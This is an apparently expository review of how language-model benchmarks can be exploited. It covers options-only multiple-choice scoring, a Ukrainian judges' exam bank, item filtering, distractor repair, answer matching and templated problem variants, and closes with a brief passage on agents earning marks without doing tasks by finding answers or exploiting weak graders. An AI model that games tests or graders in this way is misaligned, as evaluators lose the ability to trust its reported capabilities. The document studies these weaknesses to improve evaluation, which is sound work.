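Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They gave four open models only the answer options from ARC (a school science test), MMLU, and HellaSwag (which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always picking the most common answer position. Llama 2 had the largest gain, 33 percentage points on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so style alone may be enough to identify the right answer.

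Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the tests. To check this, the researchers showed each question with four identical copies of the right answer, or with four blanks, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed. No model did much better than the baseline. This rules out memory of the letter, though a model could still remember the text of the right answer.

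The second explanation was that some options look right or wrong on their own. When the models judged each option separately on ARC and MMLU, they did worse than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing the options.

The third was that a model can guess the missing question. Llama 2 wrote a question to fit each set of options and then answered it. In the 43 sampled cases where it chose the right answer and its question made sense, 42% of its questions meant the same as the original.

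### Seeing the options before or after reasoning

The options can also help a model that has the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, ran 27 models on 15 tests and varied when the options appeared:

- The model sees only the question, reasons, and writes its own answer.
- The model sees the question and the options together, reasons, and chooses.
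- The model sees only the question and reasons, then sees the options and must choose at once.
- The model sees only the options, reasons, and chooses.

A model scores higher on multiple choice than on written answers partly because it can guess. To allow for this, Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is accuracy with the options in view, A_FT is accuracy on written answers, and k is the number of options. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option items right in writing. If it guessed on the other 40%, it would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70 on the multiple-choice version. If it actually scores 0.90, then E is 0.20.

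Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they wrote their own answers. Nearly every model gained more than guessing would explain. Working out an answer and then picking the nearest option explains little of the remaining gain. Reasoning models did this on about 23% of the items they got right only when they could see the options. A program marked the written answers by strict matching, so part of the gap may come from correct answers that were marked wrong because of their form.

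Much of what a model gains from answer options depends on seeing the question too, so an options-only test doesn't measure it. Suppose an item asks which number satisfies x³ − 2x = 21 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that sees only the options has no basis for choosing, but one that also sees the question can try each number and find that 3 works, without solving the equation. Raman and colleagues subtracted what each model could score from the options alone and still found a gain in all but one of the models they could test this way.

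When models reasoned first and saw the options only afterwards, their scores remained a good indicator of how well they did on written answers. This method is hard to use with most reasoning models, because they start reasoning again once the options appear. Raman and colleagues could prevent this in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off for the second step.

In Raman and colleagues' study, every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning one when given only the answer options. Thinking for longer does not seem to be the cause, and the advantage probably comes from how reasoning models are trained or from their knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran 12 models on three tests with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy significantly in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when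 the models had the question, but in only 15 with the options alone.

### The Ukrainian judges' examination

The position tests in the last section came from a larger study of options-only scores. In July 2024 the Ukrainian commission that selects judges published its question bank with the official answers, and Ovcharov extracted 11,990 four-option items from it. In one item, about what a child under 14 may do independently, the right answer is to carry out "minor everyday transactions" and one distractor is "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code could recognise the legal phrase without reading the question.

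Surface cues are weak in this bank. Always choosing the longest option scores 0.278, and choosing the one with the most words scores 0.301. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 0.383 from the options alone.

One possible explanation is that the examiners copied the right answers from statutes and invented the wrong ones. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the opening words of every option. In 19.6% of items, exactly one option had a match, and it was the right answer 65.1% of the time. Choosing the matched option in those items and guessing on the rest would give an accuracy of about 0.33, which is above chance, so a match is a usable cue. Ovcharov reports an accuracy of 0.128, below chance, because that figure counts all the other items as wrong. The models do not seem to depend on this cue, however. In a pilot with about 200 items, Haiku did somewhat better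 on items with quoted answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat worse, but both differences could be noise.

Haiku answered each item eight times, with the options in random order. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, or 11.8% of the bank, whereas guessing would achieve this on fewer than one item. It was wrong all eight times on 3,517 items, about three times as many as guessing would produce. Haiku therefore has firm preferences among the options, which lead it to the wrong answer on many items and the right answer on others.

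### Why the filter did not transfer

An obvious repair is to discard the items that a model can answer without the question. Ovcharov's filter did this in four steps:

1. Show Haiku the four options without the question and ask which is most likely to be right.
2. Repeat this with the options in eight random orders.
3. Reject the item if Haiku finds the right answer five or more times. A guesser would do so on 2.7% of items.
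4. Reject the item if fewer than six of the eight replies contain a readable letter.

The filter kept 8,128 items, or 67.8% of the bank. Ovcharov then gave the kept items, again without the questions, to Haiku and to 18 models that had not been used in the selection. The last column below subtracts the score each model would get just from its tendency to pick certain answer positions.

| Model | Options-only score on kept items | Excess over position habit |
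|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | +0.081 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.274 | +0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.263 | +0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used as the filter) | 0.204 | −0.043 |

The other 12 models had an excess between −0.014 and +0.016.

The filter found items that other models could also often answer from the options alone. On a sample of 200 rejected items, 11 of the 12 models that Ovcharov tested scored between 0.518 and 0.789. But the filter missed most of the regularities that the best models could use. GPT-5.6 scored 0.789 on the rejected sample, which implies about 0.60 on the whole bank. Filtering lowered that to 0.515, removing only about a quarter of the model's advantage over chance.

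Haiku's own score of 0.204 is also biased, in the opposite direction. The filter keeps items on which Haiku tends to choose a distractor, so Haiku scores lower on them than it would by guessing. Models that tend to make the same choices may also score too low. Ten of the 12 models agreed with Haiku's choices 42% to 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their choices were unrelated.

Filtering again with GPT-5.6 would have similar drawbacks. If GPT-5.6 recognises some answers and guesses the rest, then judging by its score, it recognises about 35% of the kept items. Removing those would shrink the test and leave the items on which GPT-5.6's preferences mislead it, making comparisons with a rival model unfair. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different developers and accepting that fewer items will survive.

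Neither the wording of the prompt nor reasoning at length explains the result. On 400 kept items, GPT-5.6 scored between 0.463 and 0.524 under five different instructions. Asking Sonnet to think step by step raised its score from 0.738 to 0.805 when it saw the question, but the smaller rise without the question, from 0.343 to 0.388, could be noise.

### Did the models remember the answers?

The strong models all finished training after the commission published its bank, so they might have memorized the right answers. Ovcharov first tested GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end in October 2023. It gained almost nothing from the options. That fits the memorization explanation, but GPT-4o is also a weaker model, which might be why it failed.

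A second check hid one distractor and asked the model to reproduce its wording. That wording can't be worked out from the law, so an exact match suggests that the model has seen the item. On 406 suitable items, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a near-exact match 8.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 6.4%, so both have probably seen some of the bank. But they did no better in the options-only condition on the items whose distractors they could reproduce. For Gemini, the difference was −3 percentage points (interval −20 to +14).

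Ovcharov also asked the models to state the official answer from the question alone. Success at this was only weakly related to success with the options alone. The relation was clearest in GPT-4o, which could not have trained on the bank if its reported cutoff is right. These checks suggest that memory is unlikely to be the main cause, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a modest contribution. Ovcharov did not run the checks on GPT-5.6, which scored highest.

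### Options that only point into the question

Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, a collection of law exams from Swiss universities. On its four-option items, GPT-5.6 scored 0.808 with the questions and 0.228 without them. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.642 with the questions and 0.228 without them.

The stem of each LEXam item lists numbered statements, and each option refers to some of them, such as "i and iii". The longest option in all 1,655 items has 33 characters and consists only of numerals. Without the stem, a model has no legal claim to judge. Both tests cover law, so the subject does not explain the difference.

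Pointer options can still give away the answer, because the right combination may share the most numerals with the others, as "before breakfast" shared the most features in the earlier example. The results for GPT-5.6 and Sonnet show no sign of this cue in LEXam. The format also works only for questions that can be written as a list of statements.

### Is it knowledge or a shortcut?

A student who recognises a real rule of law among three invented ones knows some law. The same may be true of a model, so an options-only score above chance does not prove that a test is faulty.

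Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested models on ARC with only the answer options, and GPT-5 scored 0.557. They also read 180 reasoning traces from three other models on the same test. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the model recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. Reconstructed questions matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose the right answer, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one.

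*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audits tests for shortcuts in the answer options. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if strong models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of items from the options, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts. Removing the items with shortcuts from 12 tests left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

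A model that picks the right answer because of the answer's style can still write a plausible question to fit it, and that question will often resemble the original. A match is therefore only limited evidence that the model chose its answer by inferring the question. Raman and colleagues cite a simple decision tree by Turner and Kurzeja that scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without reading the questions. A decision tree cannot reconstruct a question, so far more than 6% of the test's items must contain shallow cues. The 6% figure measures how often strong models succeed without also inferring the question, not how often a shortcut is available.

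Training a model on part of a test is a more direct way to separate knowledge from regularities in the test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, did this with visual tests, hiding the pictures and keeping the text. They divided each test into five parts, trained a small language model on four, and scored it on the fifth, repeating until every item had a score. The model's score before training reflects what it already knew or could guess. Any gain from training comes mostly from patterns in the test.

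On VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, training raised the score without the videos from 24.7 to 42.7. The benchmark has patterns that a developer could train a model to exploit. For example, more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". On the multiple-choice part of MMMU, a test of university subjects with images, training lowered the score by 0.7 points. Yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of those items without the images, apparently from knowledge it already had.

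Whether recognising an answer counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. In the judges' examination, recognising a genuine rule is evidence of familiarity with Ukrainian law, but poor evidence that a candidate can apply the law to a question. GPT-5.6 scored 0.958 on a sample of the kept items when it had the questions, and it may well have known the answers to many items that it could also have picked out from the options, so the options-only score should not be subtracted from the ordinary score.

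### Better distractors, or more of them

Because shuffling cannot remove cues in the content of the options, the other repairs change the items themselves.

Filtering has failed on other tests too. Models given only the options score lower on GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself. But Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it scored higher on held-out questions from GoldenSwag than on those from HellaSwag. The last column below puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale, where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect score.

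| Test | Chance level | Options-only score after training | Share of the distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Gururangan and colleagues had foreseen one reason for such failures. If a test's makers remove every contradiction that contains the word "no", "no" becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction.

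Filtering can help when it targets patterns that a model would have to learn from the test. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of the items in VSI-Bench, such as questions about objects whose size was close to the average for their kind. The score of a model trained on similar questions then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them, which widened the gap between the two from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of items at random left the gap at 12.4. The drawbacks of the filtering were that it removed more than half the test and changed the mix of questions.

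Adding distractors lowers the chance level, but it can also add cues. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo writing many of the new ones. Raman and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the number of options, most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, but the trained model in the table gained more. Training can teach a model to distinguish GPT-4 Turbo's distractors from the original options, which untrained models may be unable to do.

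Some of the new distractors are also faulty. In their 2026 audit, Balepur and colleagues estimated that the share of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", and one of the added distractors is "does not change". Scores fall on such items because models divide their choices between two correct answers.

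Ovcharov replaced the distractors with real law, taken from the correct answers to other items in the same specialisation. On 197 items, Sonnet's options-only score fell from 0.386 to 0.168, well below chance, while its score with the question fell only from 0.792 to 0.746. Ovcharov considers the new version as exploitable as the old one, because a test-taker can reverse the model's preference. Simple reversal gains little, however, since someone who rejected Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three would be right 28% of the time. The greater danger is that a developer could train a model to recognise how the correct answer differs from the borrowed ones. Choosing the borrowed answers by their similarity to the question or to the correct answer also failed to bring the options-only score to chance.

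New distractors may be worse if a model writes them than if people do. Sonnet scored 0.381 from the options alone on 113 items with distractors it had written, compared with 0.274 on the human-written versions, though the sample is too small to be sure of a difference. Avoiding distractors from any model family that the test will evaluate is a sensible precaution.

Careful editing can fix a single item. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe a question that asks which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine without seeing the question, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle. They did not test this kind of editing on a whole benchmark.

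### "None of the above"

Raman and colleagues replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in one of every k items, where k is the number of options, so that models could not recognise the right answer in those items. In the rest, they replaced a random distractor, so the phrase was right only as often as chance and did not become a cue itself. They worded it as "No other option is correct" because they also shuffled the options. When models saw only the options, reasoning models' lead over the others fell from 12.6 to 5.3 points. ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, remained easy to exploit.

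"None of the above" also makes the test harder for other reasons. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on suitable MMLU items with the questions shown. When "none of the above" was correct, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it replaced a wrong option, scores hardly changed. Students' scores show a similar drop when the phrase is correct. Models may lose points partly because they choose the most plausible option without being sure of it, and partly because they are biased against rejecting every option.

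Training reduces that reluctance. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on items that included "none of the above", and its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where that was the correct answer. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong, so the model had partly learned to choose it more often.

Many items also don't work with "none of the above" as the correct answer. One MMLU item asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind, with the options "zygote", "blastocyst", "embryo" and "fetus". If "none of the above" replaces "fetus", "embryo" becomes a reasonable answer.

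### Dropping the options

Removing the answer options removes any cues they contain, but it makes marking harder because there are many ways to word a correct answer. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model answers the question in its own words and a second model checks whether the reply means the same as a reference answer. The second model doesn't need to solve the problem.

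Chandak and colleagues measured how closely different marking methods agreed with a reliable verdict on the tested model's written answers. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On hard items from MATH, a set of competition problems that a program can mark exactly, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it marked answers using the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, scored only 0.72 when it marked them without one. Verdicts from a multiple-choice version of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option on problems it could not solve in writing.

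People graded replies to questions with answers in words, taken from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions. Recent models that were given the reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Scores on the GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points without the options, and some models changed rank. Having a model grade replies written without options cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they were shown options.

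Many existing questions do not work without their options, such as "Which of the following is true?", which has no single answer without the list. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or had several correct answers. Less than half of the original set remained, with a larger share from science and mathematics. Answer matching also does not suit translation, summaries or proofs, where good answers can differ completely. For questions that must keep their options, an evaluator can still follow Raman and colleagues and withhold the options until the model has reasoned.

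Free response also moves the risk of exploitation from the answer options to the marking. A model might give a vague reply or several answers at once, and the matcher might accept one of them. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside free-response scores, so that a model that does well only with the matcher looks suspicious.

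## Does generating fresh versions of a question help?

Fresh versions of a question stop a model from scoring by recalling the answer, but it can still reuse a memorized method. Frontier models of 2026 make few mistakes on new versions of school word problems. On university competition problems, leading models of 2025 scored 13 to 15 percentage points lower when the setting changed, although some of the new versions were probably harder.

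### Templates in educational testing

An item template is a question with slots for names, numbers or conditions, and a rule that computes the answer from what fills them. Luo and Yang (2024), in *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank*, cite estimates that a professionally developed item costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. Automatic item generation, in which software fills the slots, spreads that cost over many items.

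The simplest way to generate fresh versions of a question is item cloning, in which a test writer takes an item that already works and replaces its surface details. The clones are very similar to each other and share any faults of the original. A more ambitious method starts from a theory of which features make the task hard. In a test of mental rotation, these might include the angle of rotation. The writer sets these features deliberately and lets everything else vary.

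The theory also lets test makers predict the difficulty of a version that nobody has tried:

b_j = η_0 + Σ q_jk · η_k + e_j

Here b_j is the difficulty of item j, q_jk is the level of feature k in that item, η_k is how much the feature adds to difficulty, and e_j is the part of the difficulty that the features don't explain. Test makers estimate the η values from items that people have taken, then calculate b_j for a new item with e_j set to zero. In Luo and Yang's simulation, an adaptive test that used predicted difficulties needed only a few extra items to match the accuracy of one that used measured difficulties. The better the features explained difficulty, the fewer extra items it needed. The simulated items followed the theory's assumptions, so real tests may do worse.

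In a related model, the versions of one template are siblings whose difficulties vary around a family average. Versions are interchangeable only if their difficulties do not vary. AI evaluators often assume they don't. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a set of university competition problems, describes its versions as "equally difficult". *LPDS* (2026), by contrast, deliberately varies the difficulty of versions within a template while keeping their logic the same.

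### What a new version removes

A template might read "[Name] buys *a* boxes of *b* pencils and gives away *c* pencils. How many are left?" The answer is *a* × *b* − *c*.

| Version | Name | a | b | c | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya | 4 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| 2 | Omar | 7 | 8 | 9 | 47 |
| 3 | Lena | 12 | 15 | 38 | 142 |

A model that has memorized "19" fails on the second and third versions, but one that has learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third gets every version right, even if it ignores the words. Such a model can also rely on every answer being a positive whole number below 200. If the template always mentioned the price of a box in the same place, the model could learn to skip it.

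Removing those cues requires changing other parts of the template. If Maya sometimes finds five pencils instead of giving them away, the fixed recipe fails. If the price sometimes matters, the model has to read it. A wider range of numbers makes the answer less predictable, but it also makes the arithmetic harder, as in the third version.

| Change | Memorized answer | Memorized method |
|---|---|---|
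| New names or wording | Still works | Still works |
| New numbers | Fails | Still works |
| New setting, same plan of solution | Fails | Works if the model sees that it applies |
| New condition that defeats the old method | Fails | Fails |

Some benchmarks make only the first kind of change. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new wordings of GSM8K's school problems on every run but keeps the final answer fixed, which saves the evaluator from working out new ones. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, 63 of the 100 altered problems differ from the originals only in the names of their variables. In both cases, a model that recognised the original problem could still recall its answer.

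Experts can disguise a problem more thoroughly. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of an Austrian olympiad algebra problem about positive numbers x, y and z. The altered version replaces them with a + b − c, b + c − a and c + a − b, where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, so the problem looks like geometry.

### GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic

Two studies from 2024 used new problems to test whether models had memorized GSM8K. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 similar problems, from scratch. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families, but frontier models did about as well on both sets. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more accuracy. Phi-2, a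 small Microsoft model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it was not just reciting answers.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than the middle of their range of scores on the new versions. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. The researchers also added irrelevant details to the problems, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

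### Why might a score drop?

A lower score on new versions has at least three possible explanations. The model may have seen the originals in training (contamination). Its reasoning may be brittle, failing when irrelevant features change. Or the new versions may be harder. More than one can be true, and each needs its own control.

| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
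| Contamination | Compare with a model, or with problems, for which exposure is unlikely | The drop disappears |
| Harder versions | Give both sets to people or to unexposed models | They lose marks too |
| Brittle reasoning | Compare unseen versions of equal difficulty, and repeat each one | Scores vary more between versions than between repeats |

There is good evidence that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues matched the new problems to GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 from GSM8K. Other annotators picked out the one GSM1k problem among five 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K came out, scored about the same on both sets. Contamination is therefore a better explanation than difficulty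 for other models' lower scores on GSM1k.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 competition problems from MATH, 164 from the part that developers use for training and 115 from the part reserved for testing. MetaMath-13B, an open mathematics model, scored 32.3% on the original training problems and 7.3% on altered versions that could be solved by the same method as the originals. On the test problems, its score rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. If the new versions were generally harder, its score should have fallen on both sets. Most of the other models lost little on these versions, and the losses came mainly from the training problems.

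GSM-Symbolic had weaker controls for difficulty. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, noticed that the benchmark's published example template could not produce the original question, because the original has a total of 62 and the template draws totals from 100 to 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's full 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, they estimated a difference of only 0.8 points.

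Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new versions contain larger numbers overall. They retested 20 of the open models, allowing for differences in difficulty between templates, and found significant changes in only eight. Four of these changes were no longer significant after they adjusted for the size of the numbers. In Phi-2 the effect disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that all the newer models it tested also scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, but the larger numbers could explain some of that too.

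Rewording a question avoids this problem, since it leaves the task unchanged. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) tested seven small open models on eight language and reasoning tasks, comparing scores on the original wording with scores on many rewordings. The original wording gave a misleading score for 38 of the 56 pairs of model and task, with errors of up to 15 points. Contamination should make scores on the original wording too high, but some were too high and others too low, so brittleness is the more likely cause.

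Some of the details that GSM-Symbolic added as irrelevant may also have been relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release those items, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar details for 945 questions. Scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. But some of the new details could reasonably change the answer, such as a remark that officials had reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 details to be irrelevant. On those 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be noise.

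That result depends on a model's judgement of what is irrelevant. A second model kept 36% of the details, compared with 12% for the first, and the two agreed only weakly, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. A model may also discard details that would confuse other models but not a person. But *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) supports the main finding. It used the same 100 original problems and found that irrelevant context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, and that stronger models handled most changes of format and wording.

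### Harder problems and deeper changes

Huang and colleagues also wrote a second version of each MATH problem, changing as few words as possible but making the original method fail.

| Model | Original | Same method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

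In one of the original problems, three of ten people at a round table are chosen, and the task is to find the probability that they sit together, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a set order and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the altered version wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of those failures it treated the problem as the original and answered 1/12.

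These versions need more advanced mathematics by design, so the drop alone doesn't measure memorization. The wrong answers are better evidence of it. After reading 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that misapplied memory caused about 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, rewrote 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American university students. Each problem had four versions with renamed variables and one with a new setting and a new answer but the same plan of solution. Across 18 models, the median drop in accuracy was 2.1 percentage points for the most damaging kind of renaming and 10.3 points for the new setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.4% to 63.5% in the new settings, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6%. When a model solved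 the original problem but failed on a renamed version, showing it the start of an expert's solution often helped, but this did not help significantly with the new settings.

Some of the new settings look harder than the originals. One original problem is to find the best proportions for a buoy with two cones, and the answer is a height-to-radius ratio of 2√5/5. The new version has one cone, and the same steps lead to a cubic equation with no neat solution. Hao and colleagues had a model judge difficulty without seeing the results, but human success rates would be stronger evidence.

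The scoring rule can also exaggerate a drop. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) took problems from two American school competitions, generated up to five versions of each, and gave credit only if a model solved them all. Under this rule, DAPO-Qwen-32B, an open model, fell from 92.3% to 69.8% on one competition, but its average accuracy on the new versions was 85.7%. A model with a 90% chance of solving each of five versions would solve all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even if the new versions were no harder for it than the original. The strict rule is a useful measure of consistency, but its results are not comparable with ordinary accuracy scores. DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell only from 100% to 96.4% under the same rule.

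Frontier models of 2026 also cope well with distorted text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to the text of competition problems. With one change, called Snake, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and the open model Qwen3 scored 16%. Experts can still find changes that defeat a good open model. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) illustrates this with a single problem, where a change that left the answer the same lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 70% to 20%. The evidence on changed settings comes mostly from models of 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

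### More versions or more templates?

Fifty versions of one template carry much less information than 50 separate problems. With T templates and M versions of each, the variance of a model's average score is

between-template variance / T + within-template variance / (T × M)

The first variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs between templates, and the second measures how much its results differ among versions of the same template. Suppose these are 0.16 and 0.05, which would fit a model with 70% accuracy that nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others.

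| Templates | Versions of each | Total items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.040 |
| 131 | 1 | 131 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.032 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.006 |

Adding 4,900 versions to a test with 100 templates improves its precision about as much as adding 31 templates. An evaluator who treated the 5,000 versions as independent problems would report a standard error of 0.006 instead of the true 0.040. To avoid this, Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates rather than individual versions to calculate their uncertainty.

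In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck that Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. With the same within-template variance of 0.05, scores on such sets would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 10 points apart. Ivanova and colleagues likewise argue that variation of this size is unsurprising in models that sometimes make arithmetic mistakes.

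Extra versions are more useful for comparing new questions with the originals, because differences between templates then cancel out. With 100 originals, the standard error of the change is 3.2 points with one new version of each and 2.3 points with 50. It can't fall much further, because each original exists in only one version. A drop of less than about four points would usually go undetected, so some of the 12 models in which Długosz and colleagues found no significant change may have lost a few points.

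### Public generators and fixed seeds

A generator usually fills its slots with pseudo-random numbers, which follow entirely from a starting number called the seed. The same program with the same seed always produces the same items. If both are public, the test is effectively fixed, because anyone can generate all of its items and answers.

GSM-Symbolic has become a fixed test in much the same way. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and the 5,000 generated items, and both 2026 reanalyses reused those items. Any model trained since 2024 may have had them in its training data.

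An evaluator can draw a new seed after the developer has finished training the model, then publish it later so that others can check the results. The exact items will be new if the slots allow enough combinations. If *a*, *b* and *c* in the pencil template each have ten possible values, there are only 1,000 numerical versions, and a developer could train on all of them. Even if the range were much larger, training on other versions from the public templates would teach the model the methods. Changing the seed doesn't address this, so new templates are needed. Zhang and colleagues recognised this when they had people write GSM1k, noting that new numbers cover only a tiny part of the possible problems.

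### Regularities that the generator adds

Generating new versions can introduce new cues. In a test where every problem contains an irrelevant number, a model can learn to look for a number to ignore. In Huang and colleagues' harder set, the familiar method never works and the original answer is never right, so a developer could train a model to avoid both. Mixing in problems where the extra number matters and problems where the familiar method works makes these habits unreliable.

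When a language model rewrites questions, it adds its own stylistic patterns, as with the model-written distractors in the last section. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, several of the details that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote begin with "though" or "although", and several concern an earlier period, such as last month's price or last season's weight. A model trained on these items could learn to skip such clauses without working out whether they matter. Changing the seed would not help if the same model wrote the new details in the same style.

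A model that checks its own work may miss its own errors. Hao and colleagues used o3 to write the new settings and accepted a problem only after five o3 judges had approved it unanimously twice in a row. They calculated that the chance of a flawed problem passing was below one in ten billion. That calculation treats the judges' errors as independent, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. A manual check of 10% of the accepted problems is better evidence, and it found no serious errors. However, it looked for mathematical errors, and a mathematically sound problem can still have a recognisable style. Since o3 was also one of the models tested, it would have been safer to use models from several developers to write and judge the problems.

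## What regularities do agents exploit when a program marks the work?

Agents can earn marks without doing the task if the marking program checks too little, if they can find the answer in their working environment or on the web, if the task counts as done before they start, or if a model that judges the work has fixed preferences. Fresh random values remove some of these opportunities. The largest measured effects on scores in 2026 came from answers that agents could find, a problem randomization doesn't help with.

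### What an agent task consists of

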